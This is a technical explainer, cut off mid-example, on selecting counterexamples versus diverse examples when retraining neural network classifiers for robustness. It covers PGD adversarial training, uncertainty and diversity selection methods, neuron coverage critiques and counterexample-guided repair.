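# Choosing between counterexamples and diverse examples when retraining neural networks for robustness

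## What is being chosen when a network is retrained for robustness?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them until the function gives good answers on a set of examples. Research on robustness most often studies image classifiers, which take a picture and return a probability for each label on a fixed list. The classifier's answer is the label with the highest probability. A classifier that does well on ordinary test pictures may still mislabel a picture after a change too small for a person to notice, or when a familiar object appears in an unusual place or light. Robustness means getting those inputs right too. Engineers often try to improve it by collecting inputs on which the network fails, adding them to the training data and training again.

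An automatic search can produce thousands of candidate inputs for retraining, usually more than anyone can label or train on, so someone has to decide which to keep. Worst-case selection keeps the inputs on which the network fails worst. Diverse selection keeps inputs that lie far apart, and some versions include inputs the network already handles.

### Losses, properties and counterexamples

Training works by lowering a loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. For classifiers it is usually the cross-entropy, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. At $p = 0.95$ the loss is 0.05; at $p = 0.05$ it is 3.0. With only two labels the answer is right when $p$ exceeds one half, so a loss of $\ln 2$, about 0.69, is the line between passing and failing. (With ten labels a probability of 0.4 can still be the highest, and the loss alone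 no longer settles whether the answer is right.)

A property is a requirement on the network's output over a region of inputs, for example that the label must stay the same when each pixel changes by at most a set amount. In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) represent a property as a set $\mathcal{X}$ of admissible inputs and a set $\mathcal{Y}$ of acceptable outputs. The network meets the property if its output lies in $\mathcal{Y}$ for every input in $\mathcal{X}$. An admissible input whose output falls outside $\mathcal{Y}$ is a counterexample, and one whose output lies in $\mathcal{Y}$ is a satisfying example. An adversarial example is a counterexample made by slightly changing an input the network had classified correctly.

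Boetius and colleagues rank counterexamples with a satisfaction function, which plays the same role for properties in general as the loss does for labels. The function is zero or above exactly when the output is acceptable, and the further it falls below zero, the larger the violation.

### The retraining loop

The loop runs as follows: search for candidates, select some of them, label them, mix them with the original data, retrain, and test again.

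A verifier is guaranteed to find a counterexample if one exists, while a falsifier is usually faster but can miss some. *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) describes a third approach, sampling, for road scenes. A program picks a scene (a background, one to three cars, their positions, the brightness), renders it, runs the network on it and keeps the picture only if the network misdetects the cars. Control engineers follow the same pattern, which they call counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one widely used verifier, explains that training on random samples is not enough because a property must hold over the entire region, which rules out even the few errors that people tolerate on an ordinary test set.

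Labelling can come before or after selection, and the order limits which selection rules are possible. Dreossi and colleagues get labels automatically because their program sets the cars' positions. A slightly altered photograph can usually keep the original's label. In both cases, the engineer can rank every candidate by its loss. With newly collected photographs or documents, a person must supply each label, and nobody knows which candidates are failures until that is done. Selection then has to rely on substitutes for the loss, such as the network's uncertainty.

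Retraining usually mixes the new inputs with the original data, but Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, found that mixing does not always give the larger improvement. On steering-angle prediction from road images, mixing gave an average gain of 3.7 percentage points, against 1.7 for retraining on the new inputs alone. That lead came entirely from one setting with adversarial inputs. In the other seven settings, at a budget of 50 inputs, the new inputs alone did slightly better (0.75 points against 0.26). On Android malware detection, the new inputs alone did better in 25 of 28 cases, by about one point on average.

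The last step, testing again, matters because failures can remain after retraining. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (2018) describes an emergency-braking system whose retrained detector reached about 92% accuracy on validation images, but the simulated car still hit the obstacle, though at a lower speed than before.

### Where the worst-case rule comes from

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the worst-case view its standard form. They asked for parameters $\theta$ that solve

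$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[W_{\theta}(x,y)\big], \qquad \text{where } W_{\theta}(x,y) = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y).$$

Here $x$ is a picture and $y$ its correct label, both drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$; $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of permitted changes, $\delta$ is one of them, and $L$ is the loss. The inner maximum, $W_{\theta}$, is the loss under the most damaging permitted change to a given picture, and $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}$ averages it over the data. The outer minimization adjusts the network to make this average small. If the loss is close to zero for every permitted change, no attack within $\mathcal{S}$ can succeed.

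Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). Starting from a random point near the picture, PGD repeats the update

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

The gradient gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss, the step size $\alpha$ sets how far to move it, and the projection $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the permitted region. The network then trains on the altered pictures instead of the originals. One experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, used seven steps of size 2 and let each pixel change by at most 8 in total on the 0–255 scale.

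To check whether PGD finds the worst point, Mądry and colleagues restarted the search 100,000 times around each of several test pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that other gradient-based searches would not do much better, though it does not rule out rare, isolated points with a much higher loss. The restarts ended in many different places, about as far apart as random points in the permitted region. So even around one picture there can be many distinct counterexamples with nearly equal losses, and ranking them by loss gives little reason to prefer one to another.

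This min-max objective takes the maximum inside the average, so every training picture gets its own worst change and the resulting training set is as varied as the original data. The objective does not by itself justify worst-case selection from a limited pool, which ranks candidates from different pictures against each other and drops those with smaller losses, even when a dropped candidate is the only one from its part of the input space.

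### Why engineers do not keep everything

Labelling and training both cost money. Zhang and colleagues studied budgets of 50 to 200 labelled inputs, drawn from test sets of roughly 5,600 to 25,000. Even in research, retraining can take a lot of computing time. In *A Highly Efficient Diversity-based Input Selection for DNN Improvement Using VLMs*, Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand (2026) needed about 61 days of computing to compare their method with six others on three networks, largely because each comparison meant retraining a network five times.

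Many failures are also near-copies of one another. Zhang and colleagues call the underlying cause of a wrong answer a "fault", and one fault can produce many wrong answers. To check this, they grouped failures by similarity, retrained on 85% of one group, and tested on the remaining 15% and on all the other groups. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy rose by 67 points on the held-out members of the same group and by 21 on the other groups. On film reviews, it rose by 79 and 16. They tested only three groups and one network per dataset, but the gap was large every time.

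A method can therefore be very good at finding failures and poor at choosing what to train on. Across the 22 classification settings in the same study, the method that exposed the most wrong answers picks inputs that look unlike the training data. On average, about 105 of its 125 picks were failures, and retraining on them lowered accuracy by 0.28 points, the worst result of the 15 methods compared. The best method, which picks inputs that drive the network's internal units through a wide range of values, raised accuracy by 4.37 points. Much of the failure-finding method's bad average comes from two settings, both Android malware detection on apps from later years, where it lowered accuracy by 23 and 28 points. Without them it would have gained about 2.3 points, around half of what the best method gained. One of the diversity measures also lost about 14 points in each of those two settings,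 so choosing diverse inputs doesn't guarantee an improvement either.

### Two choices that look like one

Choosing between counterexamples and diverse examples involves two decisions. The first is whether the retraining set should hold only inputs that the network gets wrong, or also inputs it gets right. The second is whether those inputs should be close together, where the errors are largest, or far apart.

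A small invented example shows how the two differ. Six candidates in a two-label task lie along a line, and the budget allows three. Farthest-first selection is a simple form of diverse selection. It starts with one candidate (here the one at 0.10, which has the largest loss), then repeatedly adds the candidate whose nearest chosen neighbour is farthest away.

| Position | Loss | Probability of correct label | Result | Worst-case | Farthest-first, all candidates | Farthest-first, failures only |
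|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.05 | fails | kept | kept | kept |
| 0.12 | 2.9 | 0.06 | fails | kept | | |
| 0.13 | 2.8 | 0.06 | fails | kept | | |
| 0.50 | 1.5 | 0.22 | fails | | kept | kept |
| 0.85 | 0.9 | 0.41 | fails | | | kept |
| 0.90 | 0.2 | 0.82 | passes | | kept | |

Worst-case selection takes the three largest losses, which happen to be neighbours, so its retraining set has nothing near the failures at 0.50 and 0.85. Farthest-first over all candidates starts at 0.10, then picks 0.90, the farthest point, and then 0.50, which is 0.40 from both. The network already gets 0.90 right, and picking it leads the procedure to skip the nearby failure at 0.85. Restricted to failures, the same procedure picks 0.10, 0.85 and 0.50.

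An experiment that compares only the worst-case column with the "all candidates" column changes both the spread of the examples and whether satisfying examples are allowed. If the diverse set does better, either change could be the reason. Comparing worst-case selection with farthest-first over failures isolates the effect of spread, and comparing the two farthest-first columns isolates the effect of allowing satisfying examples.

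Both choices have arguments on each side. Three neighbouring failures may be redundant, but a single example from a dense cluster may be too weak a signal to correct the network's behaviour there. A satisfying example has a small loss, so it teaches the network little directly, but it can help preserve the correct answer while training changes the network's behaviour nearby. The original data in the mix may already do this. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe both dangers when choosing inputs to label. Selecting by uncertainty tends to gather similar inputs near the boundary between two labels, while selecting by diversity can use the labelling budget on inputs that the network would have got right anyway. Their method combines the two criteria.

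Some published methods retrain only on failures but spread them out. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026), a study of networks that certify whether a control system stays safe, used a baseline that samples states uniformly and keeps only the violating ones. A method that first maps whole unsafe regions and takes its counterexamples from them needed fewer rounds of retraining than this baseline. The result is evidence against uniform sampling, which is a crude kind of diversity, rather than against spreading out counterexamples in general.

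No selection rule can add variety that the candidate pool lacks. *FuzzInsight* (2026) studies test generators that repeatedly mutate a stock of starting inputs. It reports signs of overfitting after retraining on failures generated from a narrow set of those inputs.

### Four measures of success

Whether retraining worked depends on how success is measured. The obvious measure, and the weakest, is known failures removed, the share of the counterexamples already found that the network now gets right. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models*, point out that a network can memorise the failures it trains on, so passing them afterwards shows little. Rerunning a failed test is a fair check on a repair in ordinary software, but for a retrained network they recommend a separate validation set, which need not come from the search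 that supplied the training examples.

A better measure is the number of new failures of the same kind. In the six-candidate example, that means testing at 0.11 after training on 0.10, 0.12 and 0.13. Failures of other kinds are a separate measure, with test points around 0.50 and 0.85. The division into kinds is partly a convention. Zhang and colleagues use clusters of similar inputs. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) uses the pair of true and predicted labels, so a 7 read as a 1 is one kind and a 7 read as a 9 is another, which gives 90 possible kinds for ten digits. Label pairs are easy to count, but failures with the same pair can have quite different causes.

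The fourth measure is clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test inputs that the network classifies correctly. It belongs beside the others because retraining for robustness can lower it. *Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* (2019) searched for changes to the scene underlying each image that made the network fail, then retrained the network on failures found by one search method. Accuracy against new attacks by that method rose from 0.685 to 0.910. Against two other search methods, it rose from 0.547 to 0.836 and from 0.483 to 0.797. Clean accuracy fell from 0.991 to 0.978.

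Retraining for robustness lowers performance on the original data much more in some experiments than in others. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported 95.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training, which gave 45.8% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. In 2018 Dreossi and colleagues added failures to a set of simulated road scenes and saw no meaningful fall in performance on their original test set. *Attack logics, not outputs* (2026) reported that retraining raised scores on the original data for every combination of network and dataset except one network on MNIST.

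## What rules are used to pick the examples?

### Ranking by how badly the network fails

The most direct form of worst-case selection ranks labelled candidates by loss. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) takes the idea from adversarial training, where a slightly altered picture with a higher loss is a stronger attack, so training on it should make the network more robust. It uses this ranking only among altered copies of the same picture. High losses are easier to reach around some pictures than others, and according to the paper, these pictures tend not to generalize well. Ranking a whole pool by loss could therefore fill the retraining set with variants of a few unhelpful pictures. To compare different pictures, *RobOT* uses first-order loss, which measures how close the search has come to the highest loss in each picture's neighbourhood.

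When the requirement is a property rather than a label, examples are ranked by the size of the violation instead of the loss. Suppose a controller's output must not exceed 10. The satisfaction function could be 10 minus the output, so an output of 10.5 gives −0.5 and an output of 14 gives −4, and the input that produced 14 ranks higher. If there are several properties with different units, their violations can't be compared directly, so someone has to choose a scale for each, for example to rank a violation of 4 degrees against one of 0.5 metres.

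For a classifier, one possible satisfaction function is the probability of the correct label minus the highest probability of any other label. Ranking examples by their violation of this function often gives the same order as ranking them by loss. The orders differ for the three-label outputs (0.30, 0.36, 0.34) and (0.35, 0.65, 0), where the correct label is listed first. The former has a loss of 1.20 and a violation of 0.06, and the latter has a loss of 1.05 and a violation of 0.30. Loss therefore ranks (0.30, 0.36, 0.34) first, while violation ranks (0.35, 0.65, 0) first, because loss depends only on the probability of the correct label and violation also depends on the highest probability of a wrong label.

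Engineers also rank inputs by margin, which can mean the distance from an input to the decision boundary, the nearest place where the network's answer changes. Engineers who have labels and want the worst failures would keep the counterexamples farthest from the boundary on the wrong side. Those without labels can't tell which side is wrong, and usually keep inputs close to the boundary because the network is more likely to be wrong there.

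Finding the distance to the decision boundary takes a separate search around each input. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues use "margin" in its other sense, the gap between the network's two highest probabilities, which takes one run of the network to compute. An input with a large gap may still lie very close to the boundary, because a tiny adversarial change to its pixels can turn a confident correct answer into a confident wrong one.

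All of these rules choose among existing candidates, whereas cross-entropy sampling changes the distribution from which new candidates are drawn. Suppose a simulated scene varies only in the position of a car, from 0 to 1. The engineer draws 100 positions at random, runs the network on each scene and keeps the ten scenes with the largest loss. If those ten positions have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the next 100 are drawn from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. After a few rounds, nearly every new scene has a car near 0.85. The name comes from the fitting step, which picks the new distribution by minimizing its cross-entropy with the samples kept. The rule works just as well if the network's own loss is not cross-entropy.

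Cross-entropy sampling can miss some failures. In the same example, if the network also fails around 0.20 but with slightly smaller losses, none of those scenes may reach the top ten, and the search stops sampling there. Dreossi and colleagues' road-scene generator includes cross-entropy sampling. It also includes error tables, which record the features of past failures and can bias later sampling towards those features.

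### Ranking by uncertainty

For unlabelled candidates, *DeepGini* (2019) proposes a score that needs only the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$ that the network gives to the $m$ labels:

$$\xi(x) = 1 - \sum_{i=1}^{m} p_i^2 .$$

An input's score is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the network's predicted probabilities would differ. The score is 0 when the network assigns all the probability to one label, and reaches its maximum, $1 - 1/m$, when all $m$ labels are equally likely. An engineer labels the inputs with the highest scores and trains the network on them.

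This can reverse the order the loss would give. In both outputs below, the first label is correct but the network favours the second.

| Network's probabilities | Loss | DeepGini score | Gap between top two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.90, 0.05) | 3.00 | 0.185 | 0.85 |
| (0.35, 0.40, 0.25) | 1.05 | 0.655 | 0.05 |

Ranking by loss puts the confident mistake first, while ranking by DeepGini score puts the hesitant one first. If the second label were correct, both answers would be right and the losses would drop to 0.11 and 0.92, but the DeepGini scores would not change. A set chosen by DeepGini score can therefore include satisfying examples and miss confident failures, which PGD is likely to produce because it keeps increasing the loss.

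One way to catch confident mistakes without labelling the candidates is to check the labelled training data near each one. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues describe DATIS, which finds the training inputs closest to a candidate in the network's internal representation. Each neighbour adds a weight of $\exp(-d^2/\tau)$ to the support for its own label, where $d$ is its distance from the candidate and $\tau$ controls how fast the weight falls with distance. The score is the support for the best-supported label other than the network's answer, divided by the support for the network's answer. If 0.2 of the neighbours' weight supports the network's answer and 0.7 supports another label, the score is 3.5, however confident the network is.

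*DeepGini* uses active learning, a branch of machine learning that selects inputs for labeling where the model's predictions are least certain, to explain why its ranking is useful. It reports that inputs near the top of its ranking improved networks more than inputs near the bottom or inputs ranked highly by neuron coverage.

Random selection is a strong baseline, even though it finds fewer failures. In the 22 classification settings that Zhang and colleagues tested, about 59 of every 125 inputs chosen by the DeepGini score were failures, compared with about 16 for random selection. But the extra failures didn't bring a matching gain in accuracy. Retraining on the DeepGini choices raised accuracy by 3.59 points on average, compared with a little over 4 for random selection. A large part of these averages comes from a single adversarial MNIST setting, where random selection gained 38 points,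 so it's uncertain which method is better.

### Spreading the examples out

The simplest way to spread a set out is to set a minimum distance and reject any candidate closer than that to an example already chosen. Dreossi and colleagues describe each road scene with 14 numbers. Four are categories (the background and the car models), and ten are quantities such as car positions, brightness and contrast. The distance between two scenes is the number of categories that differ plus the ordinary straight-line distance between the ten quantities. Two scenes with the same background and the same car in a different place were 0.48 apart. Changing only the background and the car model gave a distance of 2.0. With a minimum distance of 1, an engineer would keep only one of the first pair but both of the second. Dreossi and colleagues add only misdetected scenes to the retraining set, so their diverse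 sets contain no satisfying examples.

A minimum distance is awkward to set. If it is too small it rejects almost nothing, and if it is too large the pool runs out before the budget is full. Farthest-first selection avoids the problem by fixing the number of examples instead. It is an approximate solution to the k-centre problem, which asks for the $k$ points that leave no candidate far from a chosen one. For a pool $P$, a chosen set $S$ and a distance $d$, the quantity to minimize is the covering radius

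$$r(S) = \max_{x \in P} \; \min_{s \in S} \; d(x, s).$$

In the six-candidate example above, worst-case selection leaves the candidate at 0.90 a distance of 0.77 from the nearest chosen point, so the covering radius is 0.77. Farthest-first selection over all candidates reduces the radius to 0.05.

Finding the best set is slow for a large pool, but the radius farthest-first gives is never more than twice the smallest possible. Suppose it stops with a radius of $r$. Its $k$ chosen points and the candidate farthest from them make $k+1$ points that are all at least $r$ from one another. Any choice of $k$ centres must assign two of these points to the same centre. Since the two are at least $r$ apart, one of them must be at least $r/2$ from that centre, so every choice has a radius of at least $r/2$.

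The guarantee covers every candidate, including those unsuitable for training. A corrupted picture is usually far from all the others, so farthest-first tends to pick it early.

If a program generates the candidates, the spread can come before any selection. Uniform random sampling leaves clumps and gaps. A low-discrepancy sequence is a fixed list of points that fills a space more evenly, and Dreossi and colleagues use the Halton sequence. To get its $n$-th term in base 2, write $n$ in binary, reverse the digits and put them after the point. The number 6 is 110 in binary, which becomes 0.011, or 3/8. The first six terms are

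- base 2: 1/2, 1/4, 3/4, 1/8, 5/8, 3/8
- base 3: 1/3, 2/3, 1/9, 4/9, 7/9, 2/9

Pairing the two sequences gives points in a square, starting with (1/2, 1/3), (1/4, 2/3) and (3/4, 1/9). Each new point tends to land in a gap left by the earlier ones. Dreossi and colleagues expect this to find counterexamples sooner, and to find ones that look different from each other.

A Halton sequence needs more points to become even when there are many settings. Each extra dimension uses the next prime number as its base, so a plain Halton sequence in 14 dimensions ends with bases 41 and 43. In those two dimensions, the first 40 points run from (1/41, 1/43) and (2/41, 2/43) up to (40/41, 40/43), and they all lie on a straight line.

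Geometric diversity scores a whole set at once. An image-processing network first turns each picture into a list of numbers called features. Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *DeepGD*, stack these lists as the rows of a matrix $F_S$ and compute

$$\mathrm{GD}(S) = \det\left(F_S F_S^{\top}\right).$$

Each entry of $F_S F_S^{\top}$ measures how similar two of the pictures are. The determinant is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the feature vectors. For two vectors of length 1 with cosine $c$ between them,

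$$\det\begin{pmatrix}1 & c\\ c & 1\end{pmatrix} = 1 - c^2 ,$$

which is 0.19 for a similar pair with $c = 0.9$ and 0.99 for a dissimilar pair with $c = 0.1$. Two identical pictures give zero.

The determinant also detects redundancy that comparing pictures in pairs would miss. Three vectors in one plane enclose no volume, even if they point in quite different directions, because each is a combination of the other two. For the same reason, the determinant is always zero for a set with more pictures than features, which limits how large a set the formula can score. Like farthest-first, geometric diversity does not depend on whether the network's answers are right.

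Some requirements are constraints in a formula, such as "the gap to the car ahead is at least 5 and the speed is at most 30". A constraint solver can find values that meet them all. In *SMT(LIA) Sampling with High Diversity*, Lai, Li and Luo (2025) explain that calling a solver repeatedly is a poor way to get varied examples, because many solvers are biased towards values at the edges of the allowed range and so tend to return the same or similar solutions. Adding a constraint to forbid each solution already found takes a lot of computation, and later solutions still tend to be similar.

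Their method, HighDiv, handles linear constraints on whole numbers, along with true-or-false variables. It begins with a local search, which changes one variable at a time until every constraint holds. Suppose $x$ and $y$ both start at 0 and must satisfy $3x - 15 \le 0$ and $-x + 2y + 1 \le 0$. The second constraint fails, and an ordinary local search repairs it by raising $x$ to 1, the smallest value that works. HighDiv instead picks $x$ at random from the whole numbers 1 to 5, all of which satisfy both constraints. It then fixes some of the variables at the values found and uses a solver with randomized decisions to look for different values for the rest.

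Lai and colleagues report that HighDiv produces more varied solutions than the previous best sampler, both for the same number of samples and for the same running time. They designed it for testing software and hardware, and did not use it to retrain neural networks. In retraining, constraints that describe only the admissible inputs would allow examples that satisfy the property as well as counterexamples. Adding the condition that the network's output violates the property would leave only counterexamples, but it requires writing the network itself into the formula, which is much harder.

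### Combining uncertainty with diversity

Aghababaeyan and colleagues argue that counting failures is a misleading way to judge a selection, because many failures come from the same fault and are therefore redundant. In their example, one set of ten inputs contains seven failures, several of them close together, and another set of ten contains only four, each from a different fault. They consider the second set more useful because it covers all four faults in the example, while part of the labelling effort for the first set goes to finding the same fault again.

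Their method, DeepGD, searches for sets of inputs that have both a high average DeepGini score and high geometric diversity. It uses a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and alters its best solutions so far:

1. Start with 700 random sets, each the size of the labelling budget.
2. Sort the inputs in two sets by DeepGini score, cut both lists and join the top parts, which makes a new set of mostly uncertain inputs. The leftover parts form another set.
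3. In some of the new sets, find the 2% of inputs with the lowest DeepGini scores. Replace the half of these that add least to the set's geometric diversity with random inputs.
4. Keep the best sets and repeat for 300 generations.

The search ends with a group of sets in which none beats another on both uncertainty and diversity. DeepGD chooses the set closest to an ideal point that combines the highest uncertainty and the highest diversity found in the group. The inputs are not yet labelled, so the chosen set can contain satisfying examples, though the uncertainty score makes them less common.

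Aghababaeyan and colleagues tested DeepGD on six combinations of network and image dataset. Like Zhang and colleagues, they counted each cluster of similar failures as one fault. With 100 inputs, DeepGD found on average 47% of the most faults that many inputs could reveal, compared with 42% for the DeepGini score alone and 12% for random selection. Its lead over the second-best method in each case averaged only 2 percentage points.

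They also retrained each network on the original training data plus 300 chosen inputs, then tested it on rotated, blurred, zoomed, sheared and brightened or darkened copies of the test pictures. They treated the accuracy gain from retraining on all the altered pictures as the maximum. DeepGD's 300 inputs achieved 38% of that gain on average, compared with 30% for the DeepGini score alone and 32% for the best other method. On a twelve-layer network for CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy rose by 6.85 points with DeepGD and 5.12 points with the DeepGini score. DeepGD came first in all six cases, which is good evidence that adding diversity to an uncertainty score helps.

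DeepGD's results call for caution for two reasons. First, DeepGD measures diversity with features from VGG-16, an image network trained on a large collection of photographs, and the fault count uses VGG-16 features too. Counting the clusters a method reaches in that feature space favors a method that spreads its choices out there. Aghababaeyan and colleagues respond that clusters of failures look very different from clusters of the whole test set, which partly addresses this concern. Second, the retraining comparison doesn't depend on the fault count, but it left out random selection, which did better than the DeepGini score in the later study by Zhang and colleagues. The retraining test therefore shows that DeepGD improves on uncertainty alone, but it doesn't show how much DeepGD improves on random selection.

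The method that Abbasishahkoo and colleagues developed replaces the determinant with something cheaper. It uses CLIP, a model trained on matching images and text, to assign each picture the ten concepts that fit it best, such as "standard poodle". The diversity of a set is the entropy of its concepts,

$$-\sum_j q_j \log_2 q_j ,$$

where $q_j$ is the share of all assigned concepts that are concept $j$. Two equally common concepts give 1 bit and four give 2 bits.

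The method sorts the pool by the gap between the two highest probabilities, smallest first, and fills a tenth of the budget from the top of the list. It then goes down the rest of the list and accepts a picture only if adding it raises the entropy. Retraining on these pictures improved accuracy more than retraining on those chosen by any of the six other methods tested. Filling between 5% and 20% of the budget by uncertainty alone worked best, so it helped to put most of the set through the diversity check.

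### Neuron coverage and its critics

Neuron coverage comes from ordinary software testing, where testers check that their tests have run every part of a program. A neuron, one of the network's internal units, counts as covered once some test input pushes its output above a chosen threshold, and an engineer keeps adding inputs that cover new neurons. A finer version, k-multisection neuron coverage, divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced on the training data into $k$ equal sections and counts how many sections the test inputs reach. Other versions count outputs beyond that range, and none of these measures depends on whether the network's answers are right.

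Higher coverage does not seem to correlate with greater robustness. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) measured both across a range of networks. Neuron coverage had a weak negative correlation, between −0.16 and −0.29, with the CLEVER score, which estimates how much an input must change to alter a network's answer. It had no significant correlation with the Lipschitz constant, a measure of how fast the output can change as the input changes. Among the other coverage measures, the only positive correlation was a weak one, for a single measure on CIFAR-10.

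Those figures compare different networks, so they don't show whether training on high-coverage inputs helps. *Is Neuron Coverage Needed to Make Person Detection More Robust?* (2022) tested this by retraining person detectors on failures found with and without coverage. Using coverage did not significantly improve robustness to adversarial inputs or image corruptions.

Coverage is also poor at finding distinct faults. In tests by Aghababaeyan and colleagues with 100 inputs, basic neuron coverage found between 4% and 25% of the faults, depending on the network and the threshold. The average was about 13%, almost the same as for random selection. They point out that for some coverage measures, a few inputs are enough to reach the maximum, after which the measure can't help choose the rest.

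The best result for coverage comes from Zhang and colleagues, who found that k-multisection coverage worked best for retraining classifiers. Random selection was only a few tenths of a point behind, though, and geometric diversity was less than a tenth of a point behind. Overall, the evidence suggests that choosing examples by coverage does no harm but is only slightly better than choosing at random.

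### What each rule costs

The rules differ in what an engineer needs to use them. The table covers only choosing the examples, and generating the candidates can have other requirements. For instance, generating candidates with PGD requires gradients, even though ranking them afterwards does not.

| Rule | Correct labels for candidates? | Gradients? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Yes | No | Labelling, then one run of the network per candidate |
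| Size of violation | No, but needs a written property | No | One run per candidate |
| Distance to the boundary | No | Usually | A separate search around each candidate |
| DeepGini score, top-two gap | No | No | One run per candidate |
| Cross-entropy sampling | Labels or a written property | No | Several rounds of new candidates |
| Minimum distance, farthest-first | No | No | Comparing each candidate with the chosen points |
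| Halton sequence | No | No | Very little, but needs a generator with adjustable settings |
| Geometric diversity | No | No | Extracting features, then a determinant for every set considered |
| Neuron coverage | No | No, but needs access to internal units | Recording those units for every candidate |
| Varied solver solutions | No | No | Repeated solving |

The rules that spread examples out need no labels if they can pick satisfying examples as well as counterexamples, but they need labels or a written property if they can pick only counterexamples.

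In experiments by Aghababaeyan and colleagues, computing the DeepGini score took about 5 seconds, while DeepGD took between 200 and 850 seconds. They consider a few minutes minor compared with the cost of labelling, which is a reasonable view for sets of 100 to 500 pictures.

Geometric diversity is less practical for large sets because it is slow to calculate. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues found that one calculation on 5,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, took 438 milliseconds, while their concept-based measure took 12.5 milliseconds. DeepGD evaluates 700 sets over 300 generations, or about 210,000 calculations. At those speeds, the geometric diversity calculations alone would take about a day, and the concept-based ones about 45 minutes.

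Coverage can be slower still when it guides the search for new inputs. *FuzzInsight* compared seven coverage measures for this purpose. The slowest, k-multisection coverage, took more than 52 hours on average. The fastest, which uses a summary of the network's internal representation instead of tracking every neuron, took about two hours. Retraining on the failures they found improved accuracy by broadly similar amounts for all seven.

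### How the measure of distance changes the selection

Every rule that spreads examples out depends on the numbers that describe the inputs, so changing the description, even just its units, can change which examples are selected. Suppose scene A has a car at position 0.1 and a brightness of 0.5. Scene B is the same except that the car is at 0.9, and scene C is the same as A except that the brightness is 0.9. Starting from A, farthest-first picks B before C, because B is 0.8 away and C is 0.4 away. If brightness is recorded on a scale ten times larger, C is 4 away and is picked first.

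Comparing pictures pixel by pixel can make nearly identical pictures seem very different, since shifting a striped shirt slightly to one side can change thousands of pixels. Features from a pretrained network reduce this problem, but they depend on what that network was trained on. VGG-16 was trained on photographs, and Aghababaeyan and colleagues also apply it to handwritten digits, after enlarging them and copying their single grey channel into the three colour channels it requires. Concepts are coarser than features, so two photographs of the same poodle, one in sunlight and one at dusk, may get the same ten concepts. A set chosen for its variety of concepts could therefore miss a network's failures in poor light.

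The results depend on the formula used to measure diversity as well as on the features. The diversity measure that lost about 14 points on later Android apps in the tests by Zhang and colleagues uses the standard deviation of each feature. Geometric diversity, which also relies on features from pretrained networks, gained 0.8 points on the apps from 2019.

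## Does fixing the worst counterexample each time remove every failure?

It does for some simple models. If an engineer repeatedly finds and repairs a linear model's worst counterexample, the process provably ends with no failures left. For neural networks it can run forever, and in 2023 Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that it ends for the properties engineers usually care about. A spread-out set of examples can also remove every failure, but only if the network passes each example by a margin, and the number of examples needed grows very quickly with the number of inputs.

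### Repair as an optimization problem

Boetius and colleagues call the process counterexample-guided repair. A repaired network has to meet the property at every admissible input, and it should still do its original job well. They measure the second aim with a function $J(\theta)$ of the network's parameters $\theta$, for example the training loss or the distance from the original parameters, where lower is better. Write $g(\theta, x)$ for the value of the satisfaction function at input $x$, so that a negative value means a failure. The repair problem is then

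$$\min_{\theta}\; J(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(\theta, x) \ge 0 \;\text{ for every } x \in \mathcal{X}.$$

The set $\mathcal{X}$ of admissible inputs is usually infinite, so the problem has infinitely many constraints. The repair loop works with a finite list instead:

1. Find the parameters with the lowest $J$ that pass at every counterexample on the list. (In the first round the list is empty.)
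2. Search $\mathcal{X}$ for an input on which the new network fails.
3. If there is one, add it to the list and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

Old counterexamples remain as hard constraints, so a later repair can't undo an earlier one. Ordinary retraining only adds the failures to the training loss, so the network may still fail on some of them.

If the loop stops after an exhaustive search, the network meets the property everywhere and has the lowest possible $J$ among networks that do. Any network with a lower $J$ that met the property everywhere would also have passed at every input on the list, so step 1 would have chosen it.

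How step 2 searches for counterexamples can determine whether the loop ever stops. An optimal verifier always returns the counterexample with the largest violation, while an early-exit verifier returns the first one it finds, whose violation may be small. Both can confirm that a repair is complete, but a falsifier such as PGD can't.

### An example where the choice of counterexample matters

Boetius and colleagues give an example with a single parameter. The model outputs $\theta - x$ for an input $x$ between 0 and 1, and the output must not be negative. The objective is to minimize $J(\theta) = |\theta|$, so the right answer is the value closest to zero that meets this requirement, $\theta = 1$.

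The loop starts at $\theta = 0$, where every input above 0 fails. An optimal verifier returns $x = 1$, the input with the largest violation. Passing at $x = 1$ requires $\theta = 1$, so one repair removes every failure.

An early-exit verifier might return 1/6 instead, and the repair then sets $\theta = 1/6$. The next counterexamples might be 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3, following the formula

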